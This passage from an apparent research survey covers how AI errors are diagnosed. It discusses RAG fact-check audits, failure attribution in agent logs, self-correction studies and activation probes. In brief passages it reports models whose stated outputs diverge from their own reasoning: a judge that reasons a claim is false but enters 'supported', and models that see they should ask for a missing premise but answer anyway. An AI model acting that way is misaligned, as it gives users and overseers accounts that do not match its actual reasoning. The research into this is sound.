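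A verdict of "not enough information" did not reliably mean that information was missing. With the small stores, the system gave this verdict for 34 claims that the annotators had labeled as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it decided, but the fixed rules replaced its verdict with "not enough information."

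One of the 18 concerned a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that contradicts this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Another rule, which checks claims about what someone said, misclassified the word "states" in a claim about Nigerian revenue as a verb of speaking and so discarded a correct verdict. In both cases, a user who saw only the final output would conclude that the system needed more documents.

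Some of the judge's own abstentions depend on how much inference the auditor expects. For example, when a passage described a film as science fiction, the annotators concluded that it was not a horror film, but the judge abstained. Anthropic's Claude proposed the more specific reasons for these abstentions, which the researchers treat as exploratory.

When the researchers sent the judge all 293 small-store requests a second time, 20 verdicts changed. An audit of a single run can therefore explain in detail an error that would not have occurred on the next attempt.

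### The faulty step in an agent's log

In agent systems, the auditor also has to find the step that went wrong. Deng and colleagues, who built MemTrace, recorded every operation of four memory systems and all the data passed between operations. The average record had about 2,260 nodes. Like Zhang and colleagues, they look for the earliest decisive error, but they assume that everything after the corrected operation works perfectly.

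They do not rerun the system to check that the correction would work, because repairing an early memory would mean replaying all the later conversation. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the output of each stage when they traced MemDoctor's natural failures, so their labels have experimental support.

Five of the researchers produced the reference labels for MemTrace. Three of them labeled each failure independently, and when a majority vote did not settle the label, they discussed the case until they agreed. The labeling tool also showed them predictions from a simple automatic method, which could have made their judgements more alike. Of the 230 apparent failures they examined, 67 (29%) were due to faults in the test itself, such as a reference answer that the evidence did not support. Without this check, an auditor would have looked for the causes of errors that the system had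 not made.

MemTrace gives its diagnosing model the question and the correct answer. The model uses both to find the messages most likely to contain the needed fact, then follows that fact through the record until an operation loses or distorts it. A model diagnosing its own error would not have the correct answer to guide this search.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error in the logs of agents that work in steps. A language model first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones and how suspected errors spread. For each candidate error, it then judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the rest of the run would then have succeeded. This too relies on the model's judgement, because nobody reruns the agent to check.

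In one failed run, the task was to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth. A second agent left that film out, used the one ranked just below it, and counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly selected the second agent's step, where the right information was available but the agent misread it.

The table compares the two methods' answers with the reference labels.

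| Method and diagnosing model | Failures | Exact step or operation | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemTrace, GPT-4.1 mini | 160 natural | 14% | 36% |
| MemTrace, GPT-5.4 | 160 natural | 38% | 54% |
| DeFA, three models from 2026 | 184 from Who&When | 49–53% | not tested |
| DeFA, the same three models | 300 from Who&When Pro | 76–80% | 34–41% |

The first row is the closest to self-diagnosis, because GPT-4.1 mini had also run the memory systems that failed. Even when given the correct answer, it found the faulty operation in only about one case in seven. A variant of MemTrace that searches the log by keyword raised GPT-5.4's score for finding the faulty operation to 46%.

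Zhang and colleagues labeled Who&When, but their experts were unsure of some labels, so some of DeFA's apparent mistakes there may be labeling mistakes. Scores were higher on Who&When Pro, which contains planted errors. This fits the pattern that planted errors are easier to find, though the two collections also differ in other ways, including length. On the longest Who&When runs, with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with its best model found the exact step only 17% of the time.

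On Who&When Pro, DeFA correctly identified the step where the error occurred about twice as often as it identified the kind of error. Its categories, such as hallucination and wrong tool parameters, do not correspond to missing, corrupted and misread information, so even a correct category may not show which of these caused the error.

Imperfect labels can still guide repairs. One memory system's score rose from 59.1% to 66.7% when MemTrace was used to choose which instructions to rewrite, but fell to 44.7% when instructions were rewritten without its diagnoses. When DeFA replaced the failure analysis in a method that writes reusable advice for agents, accuracy on 100 spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. These gains show that the diagnoses contained useful information, but a repair can help for reasons the diagnosis didn't identify.

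### Replaying failures in a deployed system

*CARE* describes audits of a working customer-service system for food delivery in seven regions. A frontier model from outside the company inspects conversations continuously. It does not see which model produced them or any earlier ratings, so it cannot copy a previous verdict. A second reviewer then challenges each finding, and cases that nobody can confirm stay marked as inconclusive.

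For each confirmed failure, the system considers five causes, each with its own repair:

- The model made a poor decision with valid instructions and working tools. The failure becomes training material.
- The written policy or the prompt was wrong or ambiguous. Someone corrects the text.
- A tool or the software around the model malfunctioned. Engineers repair it.
- The inspector was wrong. The team discards the label and recalibrates the inspector.
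- A timeout or a lost file interrupted the process. The case gets no quality label.

An outdated refund policy would belong under the second cause, and a misread policy under the first. Where feasible, the auditors tell the two apart by replaying the failure with one component changed. If the wrong answer disappears when only the policy text changes, the policy contributed to the error. The auditors can also label a failure "multi-cause or unknown", so they aren't forced to choose one cause as they would be with RAGExplorer's list, which allows "unknown" only for failures that pass all the earlier checks.

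One convention still favours a single cause. If the earliest fault lies in a tool or another component, the case goes to the engineers even when the model also made a mistake later, on the grounds that the later decision was based on a faulty state. Some real model errors will therefore go uncounted.

*CARE* excludes the deployed model from diagnosing its own failures because a model that judges itself could reinforce its own errors. Over five rounds of diagnosis and training, the share of the deployed model's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace. The improvement reflects the whole process, so it does not measure how often the diagnoses were correct.

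## Self-correction experiments

In a self-correction experiment, a model reviews its own answer and then answers again, usually without learning whether the first answer was right. Researchers score the new answer, which is much easier to check than an explanation of the error. Most of these experiments use mathematics or logic problems, where the question contains everything the model needs. Nearly every error on these problems counts as misread information, so a model can correct it without telling one cause from another. The experiments are still relevant to self-diagnosis because they test whether models notice and locate their own errors, and whether a model has internal signs of an error that it could use in an explanation.

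### Reviewing an answer without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again based on that review. On 200 school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, probably because being asked to look for problems led it to switch to another plausible option.

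Earlier studies had reported gains from similar methods. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains by using the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which raised GPT-4's accuracy on the word problems to 97.5%. Stopping there kept the model from abandoning correct answers, which it could not reliably avoid by itself, but gave it no explanation of its errors.

GPT-4 also answered 100 closed-book questions that require several facts, and scored 49%. Review with the answer key raised the score to 59%, while two reviews without the key lowered it to 43%. A review supplies no new facts, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had, or from luck.

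### Finding the faulty step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether models can locate mistakes and whether they can correct them. Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labeled the first mistake in each. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Of the five models, GPT-4 was best at identifying the faulty step, with 52.9% accuracy. PaLM 2, the only model examining its own work, reached 24.7% at most, but Tyen and colleagues warn that this score may be biased because they selected the solutions partly by whether PaLM 2's answers were right.

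In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told a model where the mistake was and had it resume from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks. They find this unsurprising, since continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as solving the problem from the start. The model has to know where to restart, but not whether it misread the question or miscalculated.

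Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their solutions as numbered steps. When a solution was wrong according to the answer key, the model tried to name the first faulty step and then started again from the step before it. This corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions than a version in which the model had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. A successful repair doesn't prove that the model located the error accurately, because if it names a step before the real mistake, the steps it keeps are all correct and the new attempt may still succeed.

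*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

### Where the reported gains came from

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found two common flaws in experiments that reported successful self-correction. Some of these experiments used the correct answers during correction. RCI used them to decide when to stop, and in one experiment Reflexion's feedback came from comparing the model's response with the correct answer. Other experiments made the first attempts needlessly weak. Self-Refine, for example, used wrongly labelled worked examples for some first attempts but proper instructions for the revisions.

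Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, models correcting themselves in general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, also helped, as did training on large sets of corrections.

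Results from an October 2025 benchmark look more encouraging. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a range of correction methods on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over models and methods, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 75.1% to 80.2% on competition mathematics, but fell from 86.5% to 85.0% on GSM8K.

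Both flaws that Kamoi and colleagues describe may have affected these averages, though no method had the answer key. Some methods used web searches or other tools, so their gains came partly from outside information. Reflexion raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 percentage points with tools but lowered it by 18.8 points without them. The first attempts on GPQA also look suspiciously weak, at 18.6% accuracy. The questions normally come with four options, so blind guessing would score 25%.

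The difficulty of the test matters too. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that a method corrects, and m the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − m·a.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers on three hard tests and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones when using CoVe, a method in which a model writes and answers questions to check its draft. At those rates, reviewing raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of first answers are right. If 95% were right, as with GPT-4 on GSM8K, accuracy would drop by about 5 points. The rates vary between tests, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that Huang and colleagues and Tie and colleagues could get opposite results from models with similar tendencies to revise their answers.

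### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate missing from unused knowledge by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests 3, or the model's reply begins by giving 3 as the answer and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as

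blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A value of 0% means that the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. More than 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, although the test questions mostly were, so the training probably taught a habit of rechecking rather than new knowledge. Models trained extensively in reasoning had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on school word problems when the error was in its own reply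 (91.6% against 88.9%).

The word "Wait" contains no information about the error, so a model can evidently correct itself without anyone telling it what went wrong. It is less clear whether the blind spot depends on whose error it is. A model has to write a new reply to a user's message, but it may stop when its own reply already contains an answer and so looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

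The effect was much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge or still did not apply it. Wu and colleagues likewise found that small models recognised planted mistakes far more often than natural ones.

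### Silent corrections in reasoning models

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often correct errors without writing the correction down. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, the models corrected the mistake silently, meaning that the written reasoning reached a wrong result but the final answer was right. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

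The silent corrections might have occurred because the models ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and separately by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent corrections still occurred in both tests. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that distinguished silent corrections from ordinary correct answers, and steering the models along it made them better at identifying mistakes.

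Models silently corrected their own errors less often than planted ones. Phan and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% or less, but this is a share of all questions, most of which the models had reasoned through correctly. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K questions but still answered correctly on 1.9% of all questions, so it recovered from about one in nine of its own errors. For the other models and tests, the recovery rate was between zero and one in eleven. Models make their own errors on questions they find hard, which probably explains part of the difference between these rates and those for planted errors.

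Silent corrections make it harder to diagnose an error from a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning contains a mistake that did not determine the answer and the text does not show what did.

### Questions that predict errors

A model that can ask a good question about its own unfinished solution might thereby reveal what it lacks. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, studied this with three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B, all on mathematics problems:

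1. The model pauses partway through a solution and writes several questions about it.
2. A probe reads the model's activations before and after each question, and predicts how often the model will end up with the right answer.
3. If any of the predictions falls to 0.6 or below, the procedure picks the question with the highest prediction. A second copy of the same model answers it.
4. The first copy rewrites the current step with that answer in view.

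The probe predicted correctness fairly well before the question was answered. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest (lower is better). The smallest model's score is not very impressive, because always predicting 80% would score 0.16 on a test where 80% of answers were right.

The version that interrupted most selectively used both the probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps. Of the solutions it interrupted, 51% would otherwise have been wrong. When the probe alone decided, at regular intervals, whether to interrupt, the share was 30%.

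The interruptions barely changed accuracy. In the selective version, the chance of a right answer rose by about 7 percentage points on questions the model had been getting wrong and fell by about 7 points on questions it had been getting right, for a net gain of 0.22 points. Some of both changes would have happened without any interruption, because Luo and colleagues sorted the questions using only a few sampled answers each, and accuracy on new samples tends to be less extreme. Still, predicting errors clearly did not lead to correcting them. The second copy seldom offered a correction, since it had the same knowledge as the first. On one set of problems, a text search classified only 3% to 6% of its replies as corrections and 22% to 25% as confirmations of what the first copy had written.

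Luo and colleagues describe the signal as self-diagnosis, but the probe predicts only whether the answer will be right, not what causes an error. The same information may also be available in the model's text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a similar probe with a simple program that counted words in the text the model had written so far. On 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe picked the right attempt 74% of the time and the word counter 75%. Anyone who wants to show that a model has internal information about its errors therefore has to rule out clues in the text.

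### The argument from epistemic akrasia

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a model can become worse at telling good reasoning from bad if it drops conclusions it judges unjustified. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. A designer could prevent akrasia with a veto, which withdraws every conclusion the model judges unjustified.

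According to Agolli, the best defence of the veto is the practical one that an agent cannot tell which warnings about its reasoning are misleading, so if most are accurate, it does best to obey them all. This assumes that nothing else in the agent responds to errors that its self-assessment misses. But in a language model, a sign of error could affect which conclusions the model keeps when challenged without changing its judgments about them.

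Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that each drew a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and unsound in 900. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 140. With +1 for each sound conclusion kept and −1 for each unsound one, it scores 50. An agent that obeyed every warning would keep none and score 0.

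Now suppose that a self-assessment with no access to the signal makes its own fallible check and judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound. A veto would therefore lower the score from 50 to 37, despite the self-assessment's 92% accuracy. The veto only changes the outcome when the self-assessment disagrees with the agent, and the self-assessment's mistakes are concentrated in those cases. Agolli recommends treating a rejection as a reason to check the conclusion, because 44 of the 101 rejected conclusions are unsound, compared with one of the 39 approved.

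The numbers are invented, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown a current system in this state. The self-correction experiments support parts of the argument. Silent corrections show that information about an error can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Huang and colleagues' results show that deferring to a self-review can do harm. But they also count against the idea that current models have a good internal signal protecting their sound conclusions, since the models gave up correct answers when asked to look for problems. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the answers the model had given most consistently were among the worst affected. The activations contained some information about errors, but the model seems to have made little use of it.

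The experiments also measured whether answers were correct, while the argument concerns whether the reasoning was sound. In a silent correction, the answer is right even though the written reasoning is wrong. Agolli defines reasoning as sound if it responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is false. The shop assistant that accurately read an altered refund policy reasoned soundly, while the one that read the wrong line did not. A reliable signal of soundness would therefore help to distinguish corrupted information from misread information, but nobody has yet measured one.

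### Fixing an error and naming its cause

Self-correction experiments confirm that a model can fix an error without recognising it, or name its cause without fixing it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of them as wrong but corrected 29% when asked to verify its work. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. The recognition figures come only from wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, and GPT-3.5 may just have been more likely to call any solution wrong. But Claude 3 Haiku must have corrected many errors that it did not recognise when asked directly, presumably by solving the problem again.

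Telling each model which step it had identified as wrong lowered the correction rate to 13% for Claude and 15% for GPT-3.5. For DeepSeek-Chat, the rate rose from 17% to 27%, although the paper's abstract reports that hints hurt all three models. With only 30 errors, that increase could easily be due to chance.

Li also had each model classify its own errors as miscalculation, faulty logic or misinterpretation of the problem, which is the closest these experiments come to self-diagnosis. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to miscalculation, while DeepSeek attributed 44% to misinterpretation. Li argues from this that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. But nobody checked the classifications against human judgement, and DeepSeek's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so they seem to cover only some of its errors.

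*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports the opposite case, in which a model names the cause but does not act on it. The study gave reasoning models mathematics problems with a necessary premise removed, so the right response was to ask for it. In about 20% of the failures, the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask, but answered without asking. In one example, it had drafted the question. MemDoctor's repairs failed in a different way, when the model correctly traced an omission to the writing stage but could not recover the missing fact.

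## What untrained models say about their sources, and what their internal states show

Self-correction experiments score a model's second answer, so they reveal little about whether the model could have explained what was wrong with the first. Other researchers have asked models where an answer came from or what led to a mistake, or have searched the models' activations for this information. The models had no special training for this, so the results are a baseline for judging what training adds.

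### Telling one's own words from someone else's

To diagnose an error, a model has to identify which statements in a conversation were its own. Suppose the shop's assistant guesses "14 days" early in a chat and later treats the guess as something the customer said. It would then attribute the error to corrupted information, although the cause was missing information. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for people's ability to distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

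*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models: four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and Llama 4. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others, it received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to judge whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

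When the question came straight after the word, every model recognised all of its own words, but a model that labelled every word as its own would get the same score. When the researchers spread each trial over several turns, Gemma 3 12B recognised only 47.9% of the words it had been given, for a balanced accuracy of 74%, while Llama 3.3 recognised all of them. Some errors began when a model miscopied the word it was given. It was then much more likely to label the word it wrote as its own, which was arguably correct.

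The pattern reversed when the models went through a whole list of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they recognised 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of their own, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed every one of its own words to an outside source. Telling the models after each judgement whether it was right brought both recognition rates to about 57%. On average, feedback removed the bias without making the models better at telling the two kinds of word apart. The effect varied widely between models, and Gemma 3 12B responded to feedback by systematically giving the wrong label. After the delay, the models were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

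An assistant with this bias would tend to blame users or documents for statements it had made up. Inventing a word is a very different task from answering a factual question, though, and none of the six models was near the frontier in 2026.

### Explanations after the correct answer comes out

When a researcher points out a mistake, models tend to attribute it to themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and the older GPT-4o. Lee gave each model three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked it to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model to explain its choices.

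Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the setup. Lee counted them by searching for set phrases, which may have missed some. The 603 also include sessions in which the model matched everything correctly and had no error to explain. But even DeepSeek V4, which seldom matched all three correctly, blamed the text or the setup in only 3 of its 114 sessions.

DeepSeek V4 also gave the most self-critical explanations. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations and began 108 by thanking the user. Yet when Lee presented the answers without any framing, it matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88%. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate, at 25%, and used such a word in 2 of 114 explanations. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and used such a word in 18 of 96 explanations.

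Fluent self-blame is weak evidence of insight. When the model explains its mistake, it already has both the correct answer and its own wrong one, which is enough to write a plausible account. The account may also partly reflect habits of politeness, as the thanks suggest. And a model that blames itself every time gives no information about the cause, because it does so whether it misread the document or someone altered it.

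Self-blame may have been the wrong diagnosis. Lee chose these texts because their style pointed to the wrong ages, so "the text was misleading" would have been a fair explanation. Arguably, the information was also missing, since nothing in the three short paragraphs establishes their writers' ages. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes for this reason. A more informative experiment would reveal false ages in some sessions and check whether the model still blamed itself. Because the study used only three texts on one topic, it can show that self-criticism can occur without good judgement, but not how often.

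### How a model arrives at a source report

If explanations can be invented afterwards, a model's statement about its source might be too. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated this by changing a model's internal state between its answer and its report. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on simple facts that each model could recall without help.

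The prompt told the model to rely on a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from memory. After the answer, the researchers asked whether it had come from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). For a question about the capital of France, the expected results were:

| What the document states | Answer | Source report |
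|---|---|---|
| France's capital is Paris | Paris | context |
| France's capital is Tokyo | Tokyo | context |
| Canada's capital is Ottawa | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted on the hills | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways in which the model might produce its report:

- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
- It judges whether the answer fits what it knows about the world.
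- It draws on a trace that the work of answering left behind.

The trace would have to be in the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to process later tokens. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the word "Paris" produces different numbers after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can change the numbers without changing the words.

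The first experiment tested whether models reread a document when asked for the source of their answer. A model read that the capital of France was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with the part for an irrelevant document, and asked for the source. If the model reread the document, it should have switched from "context" to "knowledge". None of the four models ever did, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. Similarly, after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that named Paris never made it report "context".

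In the second experiment, the researchers took two runs with the same question and answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the second run's document in place. Every report then matched the run the cache came from, in all four models and in both directions. Copying from a run with the same kind of document did not change the reports. This counts against the idea that the model judges the answer by its general knowledge, because "Paris" fitted that knowledge equally well in both runs.

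The results therefore favour the trace. They also held for Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97% to 100% of reports followed the copied cache. Afendulev and colleagues add that rereading and general knowledge may still contribute to the trace while the model answers, because the experiments rule them out only as complete explanations of the report.

To find out what the trace consists of, the researchers computed the average difference between values after a supporting document and values after an irrelevant one, separately for each layer and for the question and the answer:

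d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

They then added or subtracted a multiple of d in the cache of a finished answer. In the two smaller models, doing this at three times the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, compared with at most 1.1% for random changes of the same size. The direction also worked on kinds of fact not used to compute it. They found a similar direction in the keys. Copying only the components along these directions from one run to another changed 98% of reports in OLMo and all of them in Qwen, while copying everything else changed 1% in OLMo and none in Qwen.

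The same direction also affects the answer. When the researchers applied it while the two smaller models were answering, the models switched between document and memory in 51% to 85% of cases, against explicit instructions. Random changes switched at most 4% of answers in three of the four settings and 24% in the fourth. The source report and the choice of source therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, which is better evidence that the report is accurate than how plausible it sounds.

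This does not yet make the reports reliable. The researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. At least 92% of runs qualified in nearly every condition, but the test was easy, because a program that reported "context" whenever the document contained the answer would have matched every expected report. Afendulev and colleagues also leave open whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was there. If the shop's assistant answered from memory instead of following a correct policy document, it would need to report that it had not used the document, and a trace showing only that the document was there would mislead it.

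### When memory and document agree

It is hard to tell whether a model used a document or merely had it available, because a model that has read "France's capital is Paris" would have answered "Paris" anyway. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this creates for outside observers. When the document and the model's memory contain the same information, observers cannot tell from the output which one produced the answer. This is common because many RAG systems search collections that overlap with training data.

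Deleting the document does not settle whether the model used it, because the answer stays the same when memory alone is enough. Changing the document to contradict the model's memory is more informative, but it creates a conflict that was not in the original run.

Yu and colleagues looked for a difference in the activations instead. They had nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters continue a text, once with a passage in the context and once without it. For selected layers, they computed

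shift = ⟨h_with − h_without, v⟩,

where h is the model's activation at the last token and v is the direction in which the two runs differed most across a set of examples. A simple classifier then used the shifts, along with some cruder measures of the output, to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.71 to 0.95 on Wikipedia passages, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. Leaving out the measures of the output made almost no difference to the classifier's AUC.

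The classifier detects whether a model could have answered from memory, but Yu and colleagues stress that it cannot show which source a particular answer used. It may have partly learned to recognise older text instead, because the training passages came from before March 2017 and the new ones from after February 2018. Controlling for topic would not rule this out. The classifier also worked on a collection of books, but did no better than chance on MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's passages came from.

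### Probes for the failing step

Activations can also contain information about an error that the model does not state. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave seven small open models the failed agent runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected and asked which step caused each failure. They also trained probes to answer from the models' activations. A probe scored the activation x at the end of each step by

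s(x) = w·x + b,

after rescaling x, and picked the step with the highest score.

On runs averaging nine steps, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B found the failing step 47.6% of the time. When asked directly, the model was right 14.3% of the time with the best of three prompting methods, which is not much better than guessing. On longer runs, averaging 29 steps, the probe was right 28.6% of the time and the model's own answers 7.1%. The probes also beat prompting in the other six models.

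Zheng and colleagues conclude that models' internal states contain more information about the failure than their answers do. The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. The probe may have relied on patterns in this collection, such as where failures usually occur or how faulty steps are worded, and the researchers did not compare it with a classifier based on word counts and trained on the same labels. The test sets were also small, with 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Each probe could read from 56 places in Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper does not describe using separate data to choose among them. Choosing the best place by its test score would have inflated the result.

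A second experiment supports their conclusion more directly. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, tended to focus on the failing step. Zheng and colleagues used a vote among these heads to pick a step, then fed the result into the heads that most influenced the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the long ones. The method needs labelled examples to identify the heads, but no label for the failure it is diagnosing.

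Larger models may have a smaller gap between what they encode and what they say. On the short runs, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and three other frontier models correctly named the failing step in their answers 43% to 52% of the time. All of these models were examining other systems' failures. The probes also identify only a step, not whether the information there was missing, false or misread.

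### Recall and truth in the activations

Simhi and colleagues' probe used a model's activations to sort its closed-book answers into correct answers, errors made although the model knew the answer, and errors made because it did not. The probe did better than guessing but made many mistakes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that recall can produce a falsehood as readily as a truth.

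In one study, researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual questions each and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. An unassociated hallucination has no basis in anything the model learned about the subject. For example, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland. An associated hallucination draws on a strong, real association. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned to associate him with the city.

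To sort the errors, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama, this gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Probes could tell unassociated errors from correct answers, but they were poor at telling associated errors from correct ones:

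| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The figures are AUC scores, so neither the answer's probability nor the subject's popularity helped detect associated errors. These errors were also more common for well-known subjects. In Llama, they made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

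Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two kinds of error. They sorted errors by the influence of the subject's name, so associated errors are bound to resemble correct answers when a probe measures attention to that name. But the similarity also appeared in other parts of the network and in a training experiment. After they trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

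This is a problem for detecting errors, but a signal of recall could still help to diagnose them. Once someone has told a model that its answer is wrong, an absence of recall would suggest missing information, and strong recall would suggest that the model misapplied something it knew. Strong recall doesn't rule out missing information, though, because a model can associate Obama with Chicago without having stored where he was born. The finding also may not extend to RAG systems, since none of these questions came with a document.

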